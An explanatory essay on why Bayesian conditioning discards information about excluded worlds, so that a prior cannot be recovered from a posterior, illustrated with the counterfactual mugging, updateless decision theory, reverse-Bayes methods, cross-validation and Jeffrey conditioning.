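# Why a prior cannot be recovered by inverting Bayesian conditioning

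## Conditioning, policies and the counterfactual mugging

Bayesian conditioning is the standard rule in Bayesian epistemology for updating degrees of belief on new evidence. An agent begins by assigning a probability to every possibility it takes seriously. When it learns something, it eliminates the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. Its new beliefs no longer show how likely the eliminated possibilities once seemed. This usually does not matter, but one developed theory of choice uses those lost probabilities in a small family of decision problems, the best known of which is the counterfactual mugging. An agent that did not keep them has to get them from somewhere else.

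### Conditioning in a small example

A *world* is one way things might be, specified in every respect that matters to the problem. Suppose a commuter is waiting for a bus that comes down from the hills. It may or may not have snowed there overnight, and the bus may be late or on time, so there are four worlds. Before she has any news, she gives each world a weight, and the weights sum to 1. These weights are her *prior*, P. Then she learns that the bus is late, and her new weights are her *posterior*, Q.

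| World | Prior P | Posterior Q |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, bus late | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| No snow, bus late | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Snow, bus punctual | 0.1 | 0 |
| No snow, bus punctual | 0.4 | 0 |

*Conditioning* is the step from the second column to the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into two operations, zeroing and rescaling. The commuter first drops the weight of every world incompatible with the evidence to zero. She then multiplies the remaining weights by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. The late worlds had 0.5 between them, so the factor here is 2. In general, if E is the evidence and w a world:

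Q(w) = P(w) / P(E) if w is in E, and Q(w) = 0 otherwise.

The worlds inside E are the surviving worlds, and the rest are the excluded worlds. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, restricts the rule to cases where E is everything the agent has learned. P(E) must also be above zero, since otherwise the division is undefined.

The *odds* between two worlds are the ratio of their weights. The odds of snow-and-late to no-snow-and-late were 3 to 2 before the news, and they still are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that both worlds contain a late bus, so learning that the bus is late gives the commuter no reason to change their ratio. The entry treats preserving such ratios as the essence of conditioning. But conditioning only preserves ratios among the worlds that survive the news. The odds between the two punctual worlds were 1 to 4,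 and now both weights are zero, so their ratio is undefined. The even odds between the late worlds together and the punctual worlds together are also lost.

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Snow had a total weight of 0.4, including 0.3 for snow with a late bus, so the likelihood of snow is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. For no snow it is 0.2/0.6, or one third. The odds form of Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods. The prior odds of snow were 2 to 3 and the likelihood ratio is 9 to 4, so the posterior odds are 18 to 12, or 3 to 2, as in the table. An excluded world has a likelihood of zero, so multiplying its prior weight by its likelihood gives zero whatever that weight was.

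Later evidence does not restore the weight. As *Conditionalization* points out, a proposition with probability one keeps probability one conditional on anything else the agent might learn. If the commuter is certain that the bus is late, the worlds where it is on time will stay at probability zero however much more evidence the commuter conditions on.

### From acts to policies

Suppose the commuter can wait for the late bus or take a taxi. Waiting costs her 10 if there is snow and 2 if there is not, and a taxi costs 6 either way. By her posterior, waiting has an expected cost of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so she takes the taxi.

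She could also have decided at home, before any news, by choosing a *policy*, a rule that fixes what she will do in each situation she might face. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions. Two examples are "if the bus is late, take a taxi; if it is punctual, ride" and "if it is late, wait; if it is punctual, ride". She compares them using the prior. Over the two late worlds, waiting contributes an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4 and the taxi contributes 0.5 × 6 = 3. The punctual worlds add the same amount to both policies, because her plan for a late bus makes no difference when the bus is punctual. So the taxi is again better, by the same proportion, and the weights 0.1 and 0.4 don't affect the comparison.

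Soares and Fallenstein observe that the two methods often agree, since acting on one's updated beliefs is usually the best policy. They can disagree when something in the world responds to the policy itself. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, describes such a thing as a telepathic robot, a mechanism with no aims of its own that can read the agent's strategy for a situation even if that situation never occurs. What the agent would do in one world can then change what it receives in another.

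### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) gives the standard case of such a mechanism. Omega is a perfectly honest being that reliably predicts what people would do. It tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega explains all this to the agent, reports that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100.

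The agent has therefore seen tails, and its posterior gives tails a weight of 1 and heads a weight of 0. By those weights:

Value of paying = 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100.

Refusing is worth nothing, and nothing beats a loss of $100. By the prior, which gave each side of the coin 0.5, the sum comes out differently:

Value of a policy of paying = 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

An agent with a policy of refusing gets $0 whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, a policy of paying therefore has a far higher expected value, but an agent asked to pay after the toss would be giving away $100.

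Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing even after tails. The offer comes only once, so the agent has no reputation to build. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in almost all branches of a many-worlds universe, so the agent cannot justify paying by pointing to a parallel self who collects the prize.

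According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on counterfactual mugging, there is general agreement that an agent that can commit to paying beforehand should do so. The dispute is over whether an agent that made no such commitment should pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, will refuse. According to the wiki, so will one that follows evidential decision theory, which counts what an act is evidence for.

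Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about whether to pay. One defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had withheld the $10,000 because it foresaw that the agent would refuse to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the kind of person who pays, which requires paying when the coin lands tails. Another reader answered that the coin has already been tossed, that handing over $100 would not raise the chance of the prize, and that the game will not be repeated. Both had the arithmetic right, but the first used the probabilities of heads and tails before the toss, while the second used the probabilities after it.

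The same conflict arises in a less outlandish set-up. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game that they regard as equivalent to the counterfactual mugging but that has no benefactor with strange conditions. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob cannot see her face but reasons well about how she plays. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar when she draws a high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Following this better policy with a low card means giving up 25 cents to reduce her loss in a case that she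 knows did not occur. People make a similar trade when they decline to answer an innocent question so that their silence on another occasion will reveal nothing.

### Updateless choice

An agent chooses *updatelessly* when it picks the policy that is best by a fixed prior and then carries it out, whatever it has learned since. Nesov's post appeared in March 2009, and the *Timeline of decision theory* dates the first statement of the general theory to August of that year, when Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The name "updateless decision theory" came later. AlephNeil credits the theory to Dai and Nesov together and summarizes it as an instruction to choose the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility, calculated from the prior. Soares and Fallenstein trace the choice of whole policies back to David Gauthier's work of 1994 and to a 2004 paper by Arntzenius,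 Elga and Hawthorne.

An updateless agent still uses its observations to look up what its policy prescribes for its situation, so it can act differently on different news, but it does not reweigh the worlds. Dai describes the agent as a program that receives its memories and sensory data as input and has preferences over a list of possible world-programs. When an input arrives, the agent may ignore any world-program that never calls it with that input and does not otherwise depend on its answer, without setting that program's probability to zero and renormalising. In the counterfactual mugging, the heads branch depends on the answer through Omega's prediction, so it stays in the sum at 0.5.

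The case for choosing this way rests largely on comparing how agents do across all the situations they might face. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent selecting policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not vice versa, so the policy selector does better whenever the two differ. That is true if "better" means better in expectation under the prior, but after tails, the agent that refused is $100 richer than the agent that paid. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a short post, distinguishes the counterfactual mugging from problems in which updateless reasoning benefits the agent in its actual situation. In the mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes exist, and the claim that paying has the higher expected value "depends entirely on one's prior".

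The formal versions of the theory show the same dependence. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the later version, UDT1.1, as a calculation that the agent completes before looking at any input. For each policy f it computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E here stands for a complete history of the world-programs (and not for a piece of evidence), U(E) is the utility of that history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f. The agent then adopts the policy with the highest total. The formula does not generate M. Whoever specifies the agent has to supply it, and without it there is nothing to maximise. Demski and Garrabrant add that the method works smoothly only if the prior already covers every situation the agent could meet, which they doubt any agent smaller than its environment can manage.

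In a comment on Nesov's post, a reader proposed a variant that shows how much the prior can matter. No-mega, who is as honest and reliable as Omega, pays $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused to pay Omega. A box is labeled with a number p. When the agent opens it, No-mega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays the usual game. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p dollars and a policy of paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p), so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33. If Omega comes out and reports tails, the agent becomes certain that it did not meet No-mega, and its posterior no longer depends on p, even though p still determines which policy was best.

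### Recovery and replacement

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another post from 2009, attributes the two 0.5s in the calculation to Omega's statement that the coin was fair. In the standard problem, the agent remembers this statement and gets its prior from it. Suppose instead that the agent has no such memory, conditioned on tails, kept only its posterior, and now wants to choose as its earlier self would have chosen. It needs a weight for heads, but its posterior gives heads zero. It cannot recover the original weight by reversing the update, because many different priors lead to the same posterior. Some philosophers would add that the agent has no use for the old weight anyway. If it does want one, it must get it from a source other than its posterior.

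The agent might be attempting recovery or replacement. *Recovery* means finding the weights the agent once had, while *replacement* means adopting weights by some rule, whether or not the agent ever had them. An agent that looks up "heads: 0.5" in its old notebook is attempting recovery, and it succeeds if the entry accurately records what it believed. An agent that reasons "a coin has two sides, so I'll give each a half" is attempting replacement. Its answer may be well or badly justified, but whether it is right doesn't depend on what the agent used to believe.

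*Conditionalization* describes objective Bayesians as holding that there is only one rational prior. If they are right, and the agent was rational before the toss, then working out the correct prior from first principles also reveals the one the agent had. Subjective Bayesians allow a range of rational priors, so on their view an agent could follow an excellent rule and still arrive at probabilities it never held.

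Replacing a lost prior with a different one can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose that before the toss the agent had evidence that the coin was heavily loaded, and gave heads a probability of 0.005. Under that prior, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so the agent would have refused. If it has since lost both the evidence and its original probability, and now gives each side a probability of one half, it will value the same policy at $4,950 and pay.

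## Why many priors lead to the same posterior

In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that believed the coin was fair and an agent that believed it was heavily loaded have the same posterior after seeing tails. Conditioning in general can give the same posterior from different priors, as an example with four worlds shows more fully. Let the evidence E be that one of the first two worlds is actual, and let two agents start from different priors.

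| World | First agent's prior | Second agent's prior | Posterior of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| w₂ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| w₃ | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| w₄ | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 |

The first agent gave E a total weight of 0.3, so it divides the two surviving weights by 0.3. The second agent gave E 0.9, so it divides by 0.9. Both end with 1/3 and 2/3. They now agree on the probability of each of the four worlds, although before the evidence they disagreed about how likely E was and whether w₄ was likelier than w₃.

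This pair of priors proves that no method can recover a prior from a posterior alone. A method gives one answer for each input, and both agents would supply the same input, so the answer would be wrong for at least one of them. Adding E to the input does not help, because both agents learned the same E. In *Sampling Weak Values*, a dissertation on quantum measurement, Botero (1999) notes that if the evidence has a likelihood of zero across some range of possibilities, any number of priors fit the same posterior, and therefore calls the step from prior to posterior irreversible.

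### The compatible priors

A prior is *compatible* with a posterior Q if conditioning it on E gives Q. The compatible priors are exactly those of the form

P = λQ + (1 − λ)R,

where λ is a number above 0 and at most 1, and R is any distribution over the excluded worlds.

To see that every compatible prior has this form, let λ be P(E), the prior probability of the evidence. It must be above zero, or the agent could not have conditioned on E. For a surviving world, Q(w) = P(w)/λ, so P(w) = λQ(w). The excluded worlds share the remaining probability, 1 − λ. If λ is less than 1, dividing each excluded world's prior probability by 1 − λ gives numbers that sum to 1, and those numbers are R. If λ is 1, the excluded worlds had zero prior probability, and the term containing R is zero.

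Conversely, mixing Q with any R according to the formula, for any permitted λ, gives a prior whose posterior is Q. Under this prior, the surviving worlds have total weight λ, and each surviving world w has weight λQ(w). Conditioning on E sets the R part to zero and divides the rest by λ, which leaves Q(w).

The first agent's prior has λ = 0.3 and gives 3/7 of the remainder to w₃ and 4/7 to w₄. The second agent's has λ = 0.9 and splits the remainder evenly. Infinitely many other priors lead to the same posterior. For example, the average of the two priors, (0.2, 0.4, 0.175, 0.225), also conditions to (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0). So does a prior that gives E a probability of one in a billion, provided that it divides that probability between w₁ and w₂ in the ratio 1 to 2.

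A prior over n worlds has n − 1 independent numbers, because the weights must sum to 1. A posterior over k surviving worlds has k − 1, so the agent loses n − k numbers, one for each excluded world. In the formula, one of the lost numbers is λ, and the other n − k − 1 describe R. In the four-world example the agent loses two numbers, λ and the split between w₃ and w₄. In the mugging it loses only one, the prior weight of heads.

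How much the agent loses therefore depends on how much the evidence excludes. Someone who gives unequal weights to the six faces of a die needs five numbers to specify them, since the weights sum to one. If she learns that the die did not land on six, she loses one number, the weight of six. If she learns that it did land on six, she loses all five. The loss is the same whether she learns the evidence all at once or in steps, since conditioning on one piece of evidence and then on another gives the same result as conditioning on both together.

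### Bayes's theorem in reverse

Bayes's theorem is an equation, so one can rearrange it to give the prior in terms of the posterior. Porta Mana (2018), in *Unlearning and Seyab's theorem*, does this in a dialogue between two students, Salviati and Simplicio. ("Seyab" is "Bayes" spelled backwards.) For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rearranged theorem is

P(H) = P(E) × Q(H) / P(E | H),

where P(E | H) is the likelihood of H. Salviati's argument for it is that the rules of probability do not specify which of two states of knowledge comes first in time. If someone was certain of E and then discovers that the certainty was unfounded, the equation should take her back to the probabilities she would have without E.

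The commuter waiting for her bus can use the formula to calculate her prior for snow. Her posterior for snow was 0.6, her prior for a late bus was 0.5, and the probability of a late bus given snow was 0.75. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.4, which is correct. But only the 0.6 came from her posterior. The 0.5 is λ, one of the two numbers that conditioning removed. The 0.75 is 0.3/0.4, and that 0.4 includes the prior probability of snow with a punctual bus, which the evidence excluded. She could recover her prior only because she already had information about the excluded worlds.

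A single surviving world has a likelihood of 1, so the formula gives it a prior weight of λQ(w), and the agent still needs λ. An excluded world has a posterior and a likelihood of zero, so the formula gives λ × 0/0, which is undefined because any prior weight multiplied by a likelihood of zero gives zero. Some theories take conditional probabilities as primitive, so that they exist even for conditions of probability zero, but an agent that has kept only an ordinary posterior doesn't have those values.

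Simplicio has a different objection, which is that if the agent was really certain of E, it had ruled out ever becoming uncertain of it, so it should not have conditioned on E. He suggests that it instead learned some other fact O, which gave E a probability of 1 − ε for some very small ε, and that a later discovery cancels the effect of O. Salviati answers that the agent might come to doubt O as well. They do not settle the matter, which belongs to the theory of belief contraction. Simplicio's version does help an agent that wants its old weights back, because the worlds outside E still have some weight if E never reached probability 1.

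### Evidence that leaves every hypothesis standing

An agent can reverse an update if every hypothesis gives the evidence a positive probability and the agent knows those probabilities. Suppose a neighbour tells the commuter that it snowed, a report with probability 0.9 if it did snow and 0.1 if it did not. If the commuter's posterior is now 0.9 for snow and 0.1 for no snow, she divides each number by its likelihood, gets 1 and 1, and rescales them to recover her prior of one half each.

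The commuter can recover her prior without knowing in advance how likely the neighbour was to report snow. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, write the prior as the posterior divided by the likelihood, multiplied by a constant, the overall probability of the data. She can work out the constant because the prior has to sum to 1. Her two quotients sum to 2, so the constant is 1/2, which was her prior probability of hearing "yes". This method fails when some hypotheses have been excluded, because the quotients then cover only the remaining hypotheses, and rescaling them to sum to 1 assumes that the excluded ones had zero prior probability.

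The count of lost numbers also holds for the neighbour's report. If a world specifies both the weather and the neighbour's answer, there are four worlds, and hearing "yes" excludes two of them, so the commuter loses two numbers. She can recover them because she knows the two likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.1. A neighbour who is wrong one time in ten would have said "no" on a tenth of snowy days, so her prior weight for snow and a "no" was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The likelihoods come from what she knows about her neighbour, not from her posterior for snow.

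Held and colleagues use the same division to remove a clinical trial from a pooled result. Seven randomised trials had tested corticosteroids on hospital patients with COVID-19, and pooling them gave an odds ratio for death of 0.66, which favours the drugs. The calculation uses the log odds ratio, −0.42, and its precision (one over the variance), 83.8. When the prior and the data both follow a normal distribution, updating adds their precisions, so removing a trial means subtracting its precision. The largest trial, RECOVERY, had an estimate of −0.53 and supplied more than half of the total precision. Removing it gives an estimate of −0.26 with a precision of 36.1, without pooling the other six trials again. Held and colleagues then compare RECOVERY with this result and find very little conflict. The subtraction works only if the posterior is more precise than the trial alone. Otherwise the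 prior would have a precision of zero or less, which is impossible for a normal distribution.

Statisticians also reverse Bayes's theorem to find the prior that would justify a given posterior, an idea I. J. Good proposed in 1950. This differs from recovering a prior because nobody need ever have held the one it finds. In Good's example, someone tries to guess random digits from 0 to 9 by extra-sensory perception. If she has the power, every guess will be right, and if she does not, each has one chance in ten. After 20 correct guesses the likelihood ratio is 10²⁰ to 1, so anyone whose prior odds in favour of the power were above 10⁻²⁰ should now think it more likely than not. After three correct guesses, the threshold is 10⁻³.

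### Errors in the stored posterior

Even when every likelihood is positive, dividing by a very small one can magnify an error until the answer is useless. Suppose two hypotheses each have a prior of 1/2, and the evidence has a probability of 1 under the first and 10⁻⁶ under the second. The posterior of the second is then almost exactly 10⁻⁶. Dividing each posterior by its likelihood gives equal quotients, so the agent recovers the prior of 1/2. If the agent had instead stored the second posterior as 2 × 10⁻⁶, the quotients would be about 1 and 2, and the recovered prior of the second hypothesis would be about 2/3. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the stored posterior would therefore move the recovered prior by about 1/6. If the agent keeps only five decimal places, it stores the second posterior as zero and recovers a prior of zero.

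A mistake about the likelihood distorts the recovered prior similarly. An agent that stored the right posterior but remembers the likelihood as 2 × 10⁻⁶ recovers a prior of 1/3. In general, the division multiplies a small error in the stored posterior by about one over the likelihood. The smaller the likelihood, the more precisely the agent must have stored its posterior, and if the likelihood is zero, no amount of precision is enough to recover the prior.

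Statisticians run into this difficulty when they test a model by leave-one-out cross-validation. To measure how well the model would have predicted an observation if they had fitted it to all the others, they need the posterior without that observation. Refitting the model for every observation can take a lot of computing. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) describes a shortcut from a 1992 paper by Gelfand, Dey and Chang, for observations that are independent given the model's parameters. The statistician draws a large sample of parameter values from the full posterior and weights each value by one over the probability of the left-out observation given that value. This again divides the posterior by the likelihood, one draw at a time.

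The trouble comes from parameter values that made the observation very improbable. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation approximations for Gaussian latent variable models* (2014) explains that the full posterior is likely to be narrower and have thinner tails than the posterior without the observation. Few draws come from the tails, so one or two with very large weights may determine the whole estimate. According to *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* (2022), the estimates can have infinite variance. Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia (2008), in *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators*, conclude that the reliability of such estimates depends critically on how much the weights vary.

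One repair is to cap the largest weights. Another, called Pareto smoothing, replaces them with values from a fitted curve. The 2014 paper reports that smoothing keeps the variance of the estimate finite even when the variance of the raw weights is infinite, but the smoothed weights are no longer exactly the ones that the division requires. Neither repair would help with a parameter value under which the observation was impossible. Its posterior weight is zero, so it never appears in the sample, and there is no sampled weight to cap or smooth.

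*Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) treats cross-validation as one case of the general problem of removing information from a posterior. Its other main case is machine unlearning, which means removing particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that exact removal is possible for Gibbs algorithms, which start from a reference distribution over models and reweight it according to how badly each model fits the data. To remove a data set, an engineer trains a new Gibbs algorithm on that data set alone, using the existing distribution as the reference and a suitably chosen scaling. This works because the reweighting factors, though they can be small, are never zero when every model's error is finite, so a second reweighting can cancel the first.

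### Updates that stop short of certainty

Evidence does not always make a proposition certain. Someone who looks at a piece of furniture in a dimly lit room may become more confident that it is green without being sure. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The agent divides the worlds into cells, such as one for each colour, and the experience gives each cell a new total weight. Within each cell, the ratios between worlds stay the same. As a formula, a world w in cell C gets the weight

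P′(w) = P′(C) × P(w) / P(C).

*Reversing information flow* (2024) gives an equivalent formula, in which the agent likewise divides by the old weight of each cell. Reversing the shift therefore requires those old weights. Suppose the first agent in the four-world example glimpses something that raises the weight of E from 0.3 to 0.9. Its weights become 0.3, 0.6, and roughly 0.043 and 0.057. If it knows that E used to have weight 0.3, it can multiply the first two weights by 0.3/0.9 and the last two by 0.7/0.1 to recover (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). Without the old weight of E, it cannot recover them, but it still has the ratio of w₃ to w₄, so it has lost one number where conditioning on E would have lost two. With m cells it loses m − 1 numbers, however many worlds each cell contains. But if the shift reduces a cell's weight to zero, the ratios inside that cell are lost as well, and conditioning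 on E is the case in which the weight of every world outside E becomes zero.

The agent could also keep a different number, the factor by which the experience changed the odds on E. *Fluctuation theorems from Bayesian retrodiction* (2020) notes that one can derive Jeffrey's rule from ordinary Bayesian updating by Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence, which treats the experience as an unnamed piece of evidence with a certain likelihood under each cell. In the example, the odds on E rose from 3:7 to 9:1, so the glimpse favoured E by a factor of 21. An agent that has kept this factor can divide the present odds by it to recover the old odds, and then work out the rest of the prior.

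### What the other posteriors would add

The posterior that the agent did not reach contains most of what it is missing. If the first agent had learned that E was false, it would have conditioned on w₃ and w₄ and arrived at (0, 0, 3/7, 4/7). This is R. The weights it gave to the two possible pieces of news were 0.3 and 0.7, so its prior was

0.3 × (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 0, 3/7, 4/7) = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4).

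The same holds for any number of possible outcomes. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) proves that a shift from a prior to one of several posteriors can come from conditioning if and only if the prior is a weighted average of those posteriors. This condition is a general form of the reflection principle. An agent that had recorded its posterior for every possible outcome, along with each outcome's weight, could recover its prior by taking the weighted average. But an agent that conditions in the ordinary way computes only the posterior for the outcome it observed, which has weight λ in that average.

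The name "Bayesian inversion" can mislead, because the literature on it concerns the whole set of posteriors. Fullwood and Parzygnat (2021), in *The information loss of a stochastic map*, consider a process that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, such as a noisy telephone line. Its Bayesian inverse assigns to each possible output a posterior over the inputs. They note that inverting twice gives back the original process, apart from cases of probability zero. Constructing the inverse, however, requires a prior over the inputs. *Quantifying Irreversibility via Bayesian Subjectivity for Classical & Quantum Linear Maps* (2025) uses this dependence on the prior to measure how much information a process destroys. If the process is fully reversible, the inverse is the same for every prior. If the process erases all trace of the input, the inverse returns the prior for every output.

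Physicists call this kind of backward inference retrodiction, and *Fluctuation Theorems with Retrodiction rather than Reverse Processes* (2021) states that it "does not aim at reconstructing the prior". The paper also describes a different calculation that does find a distribution over inputs. If the process is invertible, one can run it many times, record how often each output occurs, and work back from those frequencies to the frequencies of the inputs. The agent in a counterfactual mugging has no such frequencies, because Omega tosses the coin once and the agent sees one result.

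### Evidence outside the agent's own terms

So far the agent has been able to state what it learned. In the four-world example, E was a set of worlds that it could already describe, and conditioning on E preserved the ratio of w₁ to w₂. An agent can also change its mind in response to something that it has no proposition for, such as a tone of voice. Its new weights may still be the result of conditioning, but in a richer set of possibilities than the one it uses. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell asked in 1982 when this is possible, and the answer has become known as *superconditioning*. As Huttegger states their theorem, a posterior Q can come from a prior P by conditioning in some larger space if and only if there is a number B, at least 1, such that

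Q(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every world w.

One half of the proof is a single step. If the agent conditioned on some proposition F in the larger space, and F had a probability of 1/B, then the part of a world's prior weight that lay inside F was Q(w)/B. The whole weight P(w) cannot be less than this part. For the other half, one subtracts Q(w)/B from each prior weight. The condition guarantees that nothing goes below zero, so if B is above 1 the remainders can be rescaled into a distribution of their own, and the prior is then

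P = (1/B) × Q + (1 − 1/B) × remainder.

This looks like the formula for compatible priors, with 1/B in place of λ. But R covered only the excluded worlds, while the remainder here may also include surviving ones.

That difference makes many more priors compatible. For example, an even prior of 0.25 for each of the four worlds can lead to the posterior (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0). Conditioning on E would have produced (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), so the even prior is not compatible with this posterior in the original sense. But the agent could have responded to a sound that always occurs in w₂, occurs half the time in w₁, and never occurs in w₃ or w₄. The sound had a prior probability of 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375. Conditioning on it gives w₁ a probability of 0.125/0.375 = 1/3 and w₂ a probability of 0.25/0.375 = 2/3, which changes the odds between w₁ and w₂ from even to 1 to 2.

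With finitely many worlds, Diaconis and Zabell's condition requires only that every world with positive probability in the posterior also had positive probability in the prior. So if the agent cannot say what it learned, its posterior barely constrains its prior, even over the worlds that still have positive probability. Huttegger also warns against reading too much into the theorem, because the larger space is a formal construction whose propositions need not correspond to any evidence the agent had.

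Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, gives an example in which a small difference in how an observer learns a fact changes the ratios. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and the observer learns that at least one coin landed heads. In one version, the coins land behind a curtain and the observer learns this from a sign. In the other, the observer sees one coin land heads but cannot tell whose it is, and the other coin lands out of sight.

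| Outcome | Prior | After the sign | After seeing one coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Only Al's heads | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Only Betty's heads | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Neither heads | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The sign is equally likely under each of the three remaining outcomes, so they keep their even odds. After the sighting, the unobserved coin still has an even chance of heads, so the probability of two heads is one half. Both versions exclude the same outcome, two tails. But an observer who kept only the last column, and remembered only that at least one coin landed heads, would infer prior odds of 2 to 1 to 1 when the true prior odds were even.

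A defender of conditioning can reply that the outcomes in the table are too coarse. If each world also specifies whose coin was in view, there are eight equally likely worlds, and the sighting excludes four. The other four remain equally likely, and two of them have two heads, so the probability of two heads is one half. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with adding the circumstances of learning to the evidence, but prefers to develop an updating rule that doesn't require it. Either way, the surviving ratios are reliable evidence about the prior only if the agent's worlds were detailed enough to express everything it learned.

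### Testing a proposed prior

An agent that can state its evidence E can check a proposed reconstruction of its prior by conditioning the proposal on E and comparing the result with its present posterior. In the four-world example, the even prior fails because it leads to (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). If the agent finds that prior in an old notebook, either the entry is wrong or the agent did not reach its posterior by conditioning that prior on E alone. The proposals (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), (0.3, 0.6, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.01, 0.02, 0.97, 0) all pass.

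The test checks only the ratios between surviving worlds. Every prior of the form λQ + (1 − λ)R passes, so passing is no evidence for the proposed λ or R. A rule such as maximum entropy could pick out one of the priors that pass, but this would give the agent no more reason to think it had once held that prior. In the counterfactual mugging, only tails survives, so there are no ratios to check. Every prior that gave tails some weight passes, including one that gives heads a probability of 0.5, which favours paying, and one that gives heads a probability of 0.005, which favours refusing.

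## Which of the lost weights a choice needs

An agent that has forgotten whether it gave heads a prior probability of 0.5 or 0.4 can still work out which policy was better in the counterfactual mugging. If h is the prior weight of heads, paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h) dollars and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is therefore better whenever h is above 1/101, or just under 1 percent. The agent needs only a rough lower bound on h, so a vague memory that the coin was not heavily loaded toward tails would be enough.

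When the prize is smaller, the agent needs to remember the coin's bias more precisely. If Omega asks for C dollars and offers a prize of G dollars, the threshold is C/(C + G). With a request of $100 and a prize of $101, it is 100/201, or about 0.498. If the coin was fair, paying is still better by 50 cents on average, but an agent that remembers only that the coin was roughly fair can't tell which policy was better.

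### What a comparison of two policies uses

The same reasoning works for any pair of policies. Let d(w) be the amount by which the first policy does better than the second in world w, with a negative number if it does worse. By the prior, the first policy is better when the sum of P(w) × d(w) over all worlds is positive. Substituting the formula for compatible priors turns this condition into

λ × D(Q) + (1 − λ) × D(R) > 0,

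where D(Q) is the average of d over the surviving worlds, weighted by the posterior, and D(R) is its average over the excluded worlds, weighted by R. The agent can calculate D(Q) from what it has kept. It may not know λ or D(R).

A choice often doesn't need the lost weights. The commuter's plans for a late bus were equally good in every world where the bus was punctual, so D(R) was zero whatever R was, and her posterior was enough to choose between them. An agent also doesn't need the lost weights if one policy does better on average in the surviving worlds and at least as well in every excluded one. In the mugging, D(Q) is −100 and D(R) is 10,000, so the agent has to know whether λ, the prior weight of tails, was below 100/101.

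R plays no part in the mugging because there is only one excluded world. It would still play no part if there were a thousand heads worlds and Omega paid the same prize in all of them. The agent would have lost a thousand numbers but would need only a bound on their total. R matters when d differs between excluded worlds.

### A second predictor

No-mega, a being that a reader of Nesov's post proposed as an objection to paying, creates a difference of this kind. Suppose that on tails, which has prior weight t, Omega asks for $100 as usual. On heads, the agent meets Omega with prior weight a and No-mega with prior weight b. Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on tails, and No-mega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have refused.

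A policy of paying is worth 10,000a − 100t dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000b dollars. Paying is better when a − b is greater than t/100. Paying can therefore be better under one prior and refusing better under another, even if both priors have the same t.

| | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|
| Tails (t) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads, with Omega (a) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Heads, with No-mega (b) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
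| Value of paying | $2,950 | $1,950 |
| Value of refusing | $2,000 | $3,000 |

After tails, both priors lead to the same posterior, and λ is 0.5 in both. An agent that remembers the coin was fair still can't tell which policy was better unless it also knows how its prior divided the heads side between Omega and No-mega. If the division was even, refusing is better by $50. Paying is better only if Omega's share was more than half a percentage point larger than No-mega's.

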